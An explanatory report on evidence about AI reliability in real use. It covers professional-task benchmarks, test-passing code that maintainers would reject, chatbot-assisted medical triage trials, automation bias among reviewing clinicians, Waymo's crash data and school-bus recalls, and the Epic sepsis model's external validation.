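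GDPval's tasks come with the necessary material and mostly involve producing documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Many of the freelance projects in the other test need specialised software and have several parts that must fit together. A model can therefore produce near-professional work on self-contained tasks and still fail at most complete freelance projects.

GDPval also has an automated grader. According to the Center for AI Safety, it agrees with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agree with each other. The automated judge of freelance work has a much bigger problem, perhaps because a 3D model is harder to inspect than a document.

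A newer test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, developed it with 14 specialised data companies and chose the fields where it expects advanced AI to be most valuable, so the test does not represent the economy as a whole. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first despite being poor at software engineering. But Fable 5.2 was well ahead of Astra on Epoch's tasks. An employer therefore can't assume that the best model on one sample of professional work will also be the best at the work the employer needs done.

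### Code that passes its tests but is not ready to use

Researchers can compare automatic marking with human judgement on software tasks, because the same code can go through both. In 2025, METR gave an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by now an old model, 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. METR ran the agent's code against hidden tests written by the developers who had originally done the work. METR's staff also judged whether the project could adopt the code without substantial further work.

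The agent passed the hidden tests on 38% of its runs. But METR reviewed 15 submissions by hand and found that none was ready to use, including the four that had passed (*Research Update*, 2025). The table shows what was wrong with those four.

| Problem | Submissions affected, of the four that passed |
|---|---|
| Too few tests of the new code | 4 |
| Missing or inadequate documentation | 3 |
| Formatting and similar faults | 3 |
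| Code that was hard to read or maintain, or had other quality problems | 2 |
| Core function missing or incorrect | 1 |

METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of these four submissions, about a third of the average time the original developers took for a whole task. The agent's work could still have saved time, but someone had to finish it. METR notes that both projects have especially strict standards and that a more sophisticated agent might have done better.

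In a larger 2026 study, four developers who maintain the open-source projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written code changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The changes were meant to solve problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automatic tests to mark solutions. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the developers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed. Their acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points lower than the automatic score, according to a summary of the study on daily.dev. They objected to poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program and, in some cases, failure to solve the original problem.

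Reviewers do not accept all human work either, so METR also had them judge changes written by people and used the results to correct the agents' scores. If reviewers accept 70% of the human changes and 35% of an agent's, the agent's corrected score is 50%. The finding that about half would be rejected includes this correction.

The agents in this study date from mid-2024 to late 2025. Unlike human developers, they had no chance to revise their code after feedback, and METR does not claim that the gap is a fundamental limit. But the study shows that an automatic score can greatly overstate how much work is ready to use.

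### Why the same models can prove famous theorems

In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Their proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic later used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #196*). A computer could check the original version, which was too long for anyone to check by reading.

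When a checker rejects every wrong attempt, a model needs to succeed only once. Suppose it has a 1% chance of finding a correct proof on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is

1 − 0.99^500 = 0.993

or 99.3%. This is the model's pass@500. On average about five of the 500 attempts are correct, and the checker finds them. Without a checker, someone would have 500 plausible proofs and no easy way to pick out the good ones.

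A checker also prevents errors from building up over a long proof. Suppose a proof consists of 1,000 smaller results, and the model has a 50% chance of proving each one on any attempt. If it tries each result only once without a checker, it has practically no chance of getting all 1,000 right. With a checker and up to 20 attempts at each result, it completes the proof 99.9% of the time.

METR suggests that training with automatically checked answers is another reason to expect models to do better at work that a program can mark.

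People still have to confirm that the formal statement in Lean expresses the original problem. OpenAI appointed physicists to review its AI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, which describes forces between subatomic particles. The physicists affirmed the computer-checked version while the 1,147-page written proof was still unreleased, according to *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026). Confirming the formal statement can take expertise, but it is much less work than checking every step of the proof.

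Most office, clinical and legal work has no automatic checker. No program can determine whether a contract protects a client in every likely dispute, or whether a hospital's discharge letter tells the family doctor everything they need to know. A lawyer who needs ten minutes to judge each draft would take 83 hours to review 500 of them, far longer than it takes to write the contract.

When good attempts are rare, an imperfect automatic check can accept about as many bad attempts as good ones. Suppose 1,000 attempts include 10 good ones, and a check accepts all of those and rejects 99% of the bad ones. It lets through about 10 of the 990 bad attempts, so about half of the accepted work is bad. Generating more attempts doesn't change that proportion. The tests in SWE-bench and the automated judge of freelance work are both imperfect checks of this kind.

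This difference explains much, but not all, of the contrast between famous proofs and unfinished office work. A model still has to be very capable to have even a 1% chance of proving a hard theorem, and more attempts won't help if its chance is zero.

### How much weight these tests can bear

The samples are small. A model that could do 20% of jobs like Epoch's would still fail every task in an 11-task test about 9% of the time. The Remote Labor Index is large enough to give a rough percentage, but Fable 5's score of 15.8% still has a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 21% from chance alone. Epoch also gave each model only one attempt per task in its October test, so those results are weak evidence of consistency. A model might have met the standard on a second attempt, or done much worse.

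Epoch's graders know their organisation's style well, which helps them decide whether Epoch can use a chart, but a different organisation might have accepted a chart they rejected. Graders may also be harsher or more lenient when they know a machine did the work, so GDPval hides this from its graders.

Missing context probably lowers the scores. A new employee with the same instructions could ask a colleague what the chart was for, then improve it after getting comments. The models in Epoch's test had to work alone. The test is therefore a fair guide to what happens when a company hands over a job and accepts the first result, but it underestimates what a model could do with a manager who answers questions and comments on drafts.

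Human workers fall short of these standards too. Managers send back employees' drafts, and without scores for several employees on the same rubric, it is hard to know how far 82% is below normal human performance. The Remote Labor Index compares AI work with one professional's finished work, which a second freelancer of equal skill would not always match. Unbiased judges would give the second freelancer a score between 50% and 100%, depending on how often they considered the two equally good. The 15.8% score is therefore closer to a typical professional's score than to 100%, though the gap is still large.

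The remaining faults may also be getting harder to notice. Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work, describes Fable 5.2 as often performing at an expert's level but still falling well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that these gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer about simple errors or hallucinations. GPT-6 Astra's failed runs are an example. The 22% figure was accurate, and a reader could have found the mistake only by asking why those runs had produced no answer.

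## Trials in which people work with the system

Epoch and the other organisations that tested AI on professional work gave each system a written brief and let it work alone. A triage assistant, by contrast, is used by a nurse, who decides what to type into it and what to do with the answer. If the nurse leaves out a key symptom or ignores a correct answer, the model's high test score doesn't help the patient. The nurse may also catch the model's mistakes, so the two together can do better than the model alone.

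Suppose people give a model enough information 80% of the time, the model answers correctly in 95% of those cases, and people follow 70% of its correct answers. If nobody reaches the right decision in any other way, the success rate is 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.70, or about 53%. A perfect model would raise this only to 56%.

Medicine has the best trials of people working with AI, because medical researchers are used to assigning people at random to receive help or go without it.

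### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether chatbots built on large language models (LLMs) help ordinary people decide what to do about their symptoms. The team, based mainly at the University of Oxford, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine themselves in written scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema.

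Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and list the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right action for each. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions for each scenario, and participants got credit if they named at least one.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a different model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and mostly relied on internet searches or their own knowledge. Each group supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models to see how well they did alone.

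| | Models alone (average) | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot chose the right action about as often as the control group but were less likely to name a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were 1.76 times those of the chatbot group.

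The second row matters more to a patient, who needs to know whether to go to hospital more than what the illness is called, than the fall from 95% to under 35% in identifying the illness. Even alone, the models chose the right action only 48.8% (Llama 3) to 64.7% (GPT-4o) of the time. Most participants in every group chose the wrong action, and they tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

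### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for relevant conditions and found that GPT-4o had mentioned at least one in 65.7% of cases, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. The models did much worse in conversation than when they were given the full scenario. In about half or more of the conversations that mentioned a relevant condition, the participant left it out of the final answer.

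The first loss came partly from what people typed. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers examined, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be.

The models also made mistakes. One recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The model correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

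The second loss came from how people used the answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant. Participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

Doctors learn to prevent the first loss by taking a history, which means asking patients about things they have not thought to mention. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between what a patient first reports and a tidy test case. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. In a benchmark case, someone has already done most of the history-taking.

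The trial has limits. The participants were not ill, and they earned £2.25 each. Real pain might make someone describe symptoms more fully, or panic and describe them worse. The scenarios also covered common conditions, which people may recognise without help, so a chatbot might help more when the illness is rare.

### Why benchmarks did not predict the result

The same team checked whether testing the models alone would have revealed the problem. They gave the models 236 questions on the relevant conditions from MedQA, a collection of questions from medical licensing exams. The models usually passed, but in several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while people using it scored below 20%.

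The researchers then replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than real people did. They also varied too little, choosing the right action in either all ten runs or none for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. Real people and simulated patients struggled with different scenarios, and their scores for naming conditions were unrelated.

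A trial with people can therefore detect failures that neither exam questions nor simulated conversations reveal. It can also include a group without the AI. A system can score 95% on a benchmark even if people would do better with a search engine, as they did here when naming conditions.

### Models from 2024 and their successors

All three models came out in the spring of 2024, and the trial ran from August to October that year. *Nature Medicine* accepted the paper a year later and published it in 2026. By December 2026, the models were more than two and a half years old, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with current models.

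Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether the people using them would too. Some improvement is plausible, because a model that asks good questions could recover symptoms the user left out, and one that recommends a single clear action would leave the user less to choose from. Greater medical knowledge would help less, since the models tested already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given all the facts.

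The closest evidence on newer systems comes from tests without human users. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, rated 51.6% of clear emergencies as less urgent than they were and 64.8% of cases suitable for home care as more urgent. In an example from the benchmark, a user writes only "I feel dizzy". The chatbot should ask for more detail, because weakness on one side of the body would make this an emergency, while a skipped meal and a quick recovery might need only simple advice. It does ask, but at the very end of its answer, where a dizzy person could easily miss the question.

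*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) disputes how far the ChatGPT Health figures apply to ordinary use. It tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, in an exam format and with patient-style messages. Average accuracy was 63.6% in the exam format and 70.1% with the patient-style messages. In one comparison, GPT-5.2 was right in only 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a lettered option, but in all 25 when it could reply in its own words. Exam formats can thus make a chatbot look worse than it is, although the Oxford trial found the opposite with MedQA. Even with the patient-style messages, about three answers in ten were wrong, and the study did not include real users, who might also misread the answers.

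### Trials in which the AI helped, and one in which it did not

People with more training can gain a great deal from a language model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Those with a model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. On a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the assisted students were right and none of the others were. The students differed from the public in the Oxford trial in two ways. They knew which details of a case to pass on, and the model could supply a diagnosis that they were unlikely to think of.

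Training alone does not explain the difference. In *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, a small randomised trial, teams of students made decisions in simulated emergencies. Access to a model made them neither faster nor more accurate. In three of the 18 scenarios, every team with the model chose the wrong answer. Members of these teams also talked to each other less and often left the decision to the model. Observers thought badly worded questions and too much trust in the model's answers contributed, but the researchers did not measure either.

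Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, tried a different arrangement with real patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes AI Consult, a system that Penda built on an OpenAI model. The system reads the clinician's notes during the visit and raises an alert when it detects a possible mistake. The clinician doesn't have to think of a question or write a separate description of the patient, and can ignore the alert.

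The study, by staff of Penda and OpenAI, covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had AI Consult. These are relative reductions, so clinicians with the system still made 84 diagnostic errors for every 100 made by those without it. The reviewers judged the quality of care from the notes, and a trial that measured patients' recovery would better test whether the system makes people healthier.

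Penda's earlier attempts show how much depends on the design. It first used decision trees, which are fixed sequences of questions and rules, to give clinicians reminders about some common conditions, but these could not handle the variety of patients. It then tried an earlier language-model assistant and found that the assistant needed to intervene at the right moments without causing alert fatigue, in which clinicians see so many warnings that they stop reading them.

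Evidence of this quality is scarce for triage. The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found only four eligible studies, published between 2018 and 2024. All four studies tested systems that used fixed rules rather than machine learning.

### Microsoft's simulated cases

The most impressive recent comparison of AI with doctors did not involve real consultations. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied a paper in *Science* on the MAI-DxO system. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, the system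 scored 80% and physicians 47%.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of an earlier version of the study, describes how the simulation works. The physician or AI system starts with a short summary of the case and must then ask questions or order tests. A separate language model, called the gatekeeper, has the full case and reveals only what the physician or system asks for. After each reply, the physician or system can ask for more or commit to a diagnosis.

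This task is harder and more realistic than the one the Oxford models faced alone, because the system has to gather the facts itself. But the gatekeeper answers from a written medical record, whereas a frightened patient may misunderstand the question, forget when the pain started or mention the important symptom only at the end of the visit. The Oxford team's experience with simulated patients is a good reason not to assume the score would be the same with real ones.

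No doctor used MAI-DxO in the comparison either, so the study doesn't show how well doctors and the system would work together. The physicians worked individually, without the specialists they could normally consult. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians.

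A separate study tested an OpenAI model on written information about emergency department patients. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. *In real world test an AI model did better than ER doctors*, from The Public's Radio, notes that the research relied on text alone, while doctors also respond to how a patient looks and sounds. Someone had already examined the patients and selected the important details for that text.

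Together, these results make it hard to argue that current AI lacks the medical knowledge to help. It is still uncertain how much of that knowledge remains useful when a hurried nurse or a worried patient is using the system.

### Automation bias

Organisations often respond to unreliable AI by having a person review its output, and EU law requires human oversight of high-risk systems such as those used for emergency triage. Review protects patients only if the reviewer notices the errors. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong.

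In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. They deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the right rating.

| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
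| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right and a large difference when it was wrong. If the suggestions were right 90% of the time, the inexperienced radiologists would score 0.9 × 79.7 + 0.1 × 19.8, or about 74% overall, and the very experienced ones about 79%. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would see a gap of five points, though the gap would be 26 points when the suggestion was wrong.

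Language models cause the same problem. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 skin-disease questions with a model's help, giving 736 paired decisions. Some of the model's answers and citations were wrong. The invitation described the study as an evaluation of a decision-support tool and did not mention the errors, which was sensible because physicians who expect planted mistakes will look for them.

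The two halves of that title are compatible. Suppose a physician working alone is right 70% of the time and a model is right 86% of the time. If the physician copies the model's answers, their accuracy rises by 16 percentage points, but they also accept all its errors, including some on questions they would have answered correctly alone.

People can make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists with AI assistance read chest X-rays no better than radiologists without it, and both did worse than the AI alone. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical may therefore just replace some errors with others.

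### How much a reviewer removes

If a system makes errors in 5% of cases and a reviewer catches 80% of them, the remaining error rate is

5% × (1 − 0.80) = 1%

If the reviewer becomes less vigilant and catches only 20% of errors, mistakes get through for 4% of patients. That is 40 mistakes per 1,000 patients instead of 10, with the same software and reviewer.

A reviewer can introduce errors, just as an agent can when it changes steps that were already right. If a system gets about 5% of answers wrong, a reviewer who catches 80% of those errors but wrongly overrules 3% of the right answers leaves an error rate of about 3.9%.

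A better model can also produce a worse result, because it is hard for reviewers to stay alert when only one answer in 50 is wrong. If the model's error rate improves from 5% to 2%, but the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 80% to 20%, the final error rate rises from 1% to 1.6%. These figures are hypothetical, but a hospital that upgrades its model cannot assume that its reviewers will stay as vigilant as before.

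Like the researchers, a hospital can add known errors to a sample of practice cases, without announcing which ones, and count how many its reviewers catch. Recording how often reviewers approve the system's answers is no substitute, because a 99% approval rate could mean that the system is excellent or that the reviewers are not reading its answers.

### The time that checking takes

Checking the AI's output takes up time the AI was supposed to save. In a test using skin-disease questions, researchers left out 249 of 2,207 because the model had cited more than five passages for each, which would have been too much for the physicians to read. That was reasonable in an experiment, but a clinic can't leave out patients whose answers come with a lot of evidence. In the trauma trial, teams kept pausing to consult the model or read its output, which replaced some of the discussion that helps a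 team notice mistakes.

In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced software developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet the developers estimated afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. They accepted less than half of the code the AI produced, and spent part of their time reviewing and repairing it. The tools date from early 2025, and newer ones may well save time, but the developers' misjudgement remains relevant because managers often rely on staff's own estimates of the time AI saves.

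AI saves time on a task only if checking takes less time than the reviewer would need to do the work from scratch, after allowing for outputs that the reviewer has to redo:

checking time < (1 − share redone) × time to do the work by hand

Suppose a doctor takes ten minutes to write a discharge letter and has to rewrite 30% of the AI's drafts. The AI then saves time only if checking a draft takes less than seven minutes on average. That should be easy if the doctor knows the patient. A doctor who has to read the whole record to check for omissions, the errors a quick read is most likely to miss, may need longer.

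Checking an AI's triage rating means doing most of the triage again. A nurse who assesses the patient and records an urgency level before seeing the AI's rating has the best protection against automation bias. The hospital saves no nursing time this way, but it gets a second opinion, which may be worth paying for. If the nurse sees the AI's rating first and has 20 seconds to approve it, the hospital saves time but loses much of the protection.

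## Monitoring data from systems in service

A hospital that buys an AI triage system after a successful trial still doesn't know how well the system will work next winter, with new staff and a different mix of patients. The hospital can find out only by keeping records while the system is in use. Those records can cover far more patients than any trial, and they continue for years.

Monitoring data also have serious weaknesses. Nobody chooses at random which patients or car journeys involve an AI system, so if deaths fall after a hospital installs a warning system, the cause may be the software or the six nurses the hospital hired that month. The organisation that runs the system also usually decides what to publish.

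### Crash rates of driverless taxis

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five US urban areas with no human driver. The company publishes its crash rates beside an estimate for human drivers on similar streets. It counts crashes regardless of who caused them.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
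| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The first row is based on about three crashes, where average human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, chance alone means the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 85% to 99%.

Waymo calculates the human rate for injury crashes in four steps:

1. It takes police records of passenger-vehicle crashes in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways.
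2. It divides the number of vehicles in those crashes by the miles people drove there.
3. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes.
4. It raises the result, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes never reach the police.

The last step increases the human rate by almost half. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

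The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, provides an independent check. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) uses the crash reports that US law requires of companies with automated vehicles. Many of these describe a scrape that no ordinary driver would report, so the researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met or might have met this standard in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Their rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. Their injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

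For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo's study uses a human rate of 6.71 per million miles and the institute's uses 1.27. Waymo adds unreported human crashes and weights the rate towards busy streets. The institute uses the average for the whole urban area and, instead of adding unreported crashes, removes minor ones from Waymo's count. The crash rate of Waymo's cars is 90% lower than the human rate by Waymo's method and 76% lower by the institute's, so the advantage is large either way, but its size depends a good deal on the method.

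Some doubts apply to both. The institute still had to rely on Waymo for mileage data, and it could not study other companies because they publish little or no such data. The Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, so there were fewer people who could be injured. The human average also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues point out that a crash rate below that average does not by itself make a system safe.

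Even so, this is the strongest evidence that an AI system can be highly reliable within a defined scope, even one as open as city streets.

### The school-bus failures

In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past some school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing to pick up or drop off children. US drivers generally have to stop for these buses. The buses make such stops on ordinary streets at ordinary hours, well within the conditions Waymo's cars are designed for.

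In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, why its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove on. The cars already had a feature that stops them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. With the new predictions, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way, so it drove on. Each rule made sense alone, and the failure appeared only when the update changed how they interacted.

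Monitoring led to a fix within eight weeks of the first known case, on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated every affected car so that staying stopped for a bus took priority over getting out of its way. In December it recalled 3,067 vehicles, but none had to visit a garage because they already had the new software. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

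The update did not end the problem. Austin's school district counted 19 violations, five of them after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo said software updates were in place, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those five may have involved cars that had not yet received the update, but later cases did not. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a bus and sent the company's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), also reports that five other vehicles passed the same bus. This failure came from the human safeguard, a different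 cause from the one Waymo had fixed.

Another Waymo car passed an Austin school bus on 25 March (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing*). In November 2026 NHTSA began reviewing whether the recall had worked, because most incidents had happened after the update (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The review covers 2,895 vehicles. Waymo responded that it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That is encouraging but not conclusive, since a citation requires a camera or a police officer, and schools close for the summer.

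These incidents would not show up in the crash rates, because nobody was hit. Nor can a failure rate be calculated from the 12 citations without knowing how many stopped school buses the cars had encountered, and miles driven are a poor substitute for that count. When NHTSA opened its first investigation in October 2025, the fleet was covering about two million miles a week, and the regulator inferred from the mileage that other such incidents had probably already happened.

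### Repairing a system by narrowing its scope

Waymo responded to two other failures by changing where and when its cars may drive. On 20 April 2026, an empty car detected flood water that might be impassable on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept driving. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes this as an interim remedy for 3,791 vehicles while the company develops a permanent one.

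In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they might enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that several had driven past ramp closures. According to NHTSA's recall notice, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could improve the software.

Narrowing a system's scope is quick and does not require solving the technical problem, but it works only if the system can recognise or avoid the excluded conditions. A self-driving car can avoid a road that its map marks as closed, but a hospital cannot exclude patients with unusual heart attacks from its triage assistant's scope, because the assistant is meant to identify them.

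### What Waymo's record required

Waymo had several advantages that few users of AI have:

- **Years of driving.** The company began as a Google project in 2009 and spent over a decade testing with people behind the wheel. Its driverless mileage in Phoenix then grew from 74,000 miles in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024.
- **Detailed maps.** Engineers can alter the map of the service area to close a road to the whole fleet.
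- **Many sensors.** Cameras, radar and lasers observe the same scene in different ways, so one can detect what another misses. They also record what happened, which gives engineers good evidence after a failure.
- **Remote staff.** A car that is unsure can ask a person, although the January incident shows that this person can be wrong.
- **Gradual expansion.** Waymo opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and its driverless cars stayed off freeways through 2024. It also releases software to the fleet in stages.

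The crash data show that this combination can work, but not how much each part contributed, because no one has run the same fleet without maps or remote staff.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic health records, built a model to warn hospital staff about patients who might be developing sepsis. The model had one stated use and took its inputs from the hospital's own records. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outside researchers published a large test of it.

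The discrimination score of Epic's sepsis prediction model measures how often a patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than a patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic's documents listed a score of 0.76 to 0.83. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues measured 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

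At the alert threshold studied, Epic's sepsis model raised alerts for 6,971 hospital stays, or 18% of the total. Sepsis developed in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 (67%) of them. Only 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis. Epic disputed the findings and argued that hospitals should adjust the model to their own patients before using it.

Later work suggests why the company's own figures looked better. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Fahad Kamran and colleagues evaluated the same model at different points in patients' hospital stays. When all its predictions were included, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. That fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the medical criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, the usual test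 for infection in the blood. Much of the model's apparent performance thus came from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, and a warning is least useful at that point.

Epic released a revised model in 2022, changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and recommended that hospitals train the model on their own data. The 2021 results therefore don't describe the current product. Even a weak model can help if its alerts reach someone who can act on them. In a small randomised trial of the old score in Cleveland, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) sent its alerts to emergency doctors and pharmacists, and patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours instead of 3.0.

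### Recalls of medical AI

The Epic model reached hospitals without FDA clearance. For devices that the FDA does authorise, recalls are on public record. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Branden Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI devices authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, accounted for 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls, and about 43% of the 182 came within a year of authorisation. Most of the recalled devices had not been through a clinical trial.

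The early timing of the recalls is suggestive, but it partly reflects how new the devices are. The FDA had authorised many of the 950 devices only recently, and a device that has been on sale for a year can only have had an early recall. The share of recalls that come early will probably fall as the devices age. A recall can also concern a scanner's hardware or an ordinary software bug rather than the AI.

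*Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (2024), by Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues, reviewed 521 FDA authorisations and found no published clinical validation for 226 of them (43%). Only 22 had support from a randomised trial. The other devices aren't necessarily bad, but for many of them the first large test on patients takes place after launch, when problems are found only if someone looks for them.

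Recalls are a poor way to find the kind of failure that Wong and colleagues measured. Users notice a frozen screen, but a risk score that is slightly too low for thousands of patients looks normal in each case. A doctor who treats one patient with a missed infection cannot tell whether the model misses 5% of such cases or 67%.

### How performance drifts

A model can also get worse without anyone touching it, because distribution shift can begin after launch. With a triage or sepsis model, this typically happens in five steps:

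1. The developers fit the model to past records and choose a score at which it raises an alert.
2. The inputs change. The laboratory may buy an analyser that gives slightly higher readings, or the software may start to record a pain score of zero whenever a nurse skips the question.
3. The model treats the new inputs as it treated the old ones, although they no longer mean the same thing.
4. The risk scores shift while the alert threshold stays put, so the model misses more cases or raises more false alarms.
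5. The software runs normally and shows no error message. Staff may not notice until somebody compares its predictions with what happened to the patients.

Driverless cars face the same problem when a city adds cycle lanes or people start riding a new kind of scooter.

A change in the mix of patients can by itself make a model's alerts less reliable. Suppose a model always catches 80% of sepsis cases and raises false alarms for 10% of other patients. If 100 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, the model raises 80 correct alerts and 90 false ones, so 47% of alerts are right. If only 20 have sepsis, it raises 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so 14% are right. The model is no worse at recognising sepsis, but nurses have much less reason to respond to each alert.

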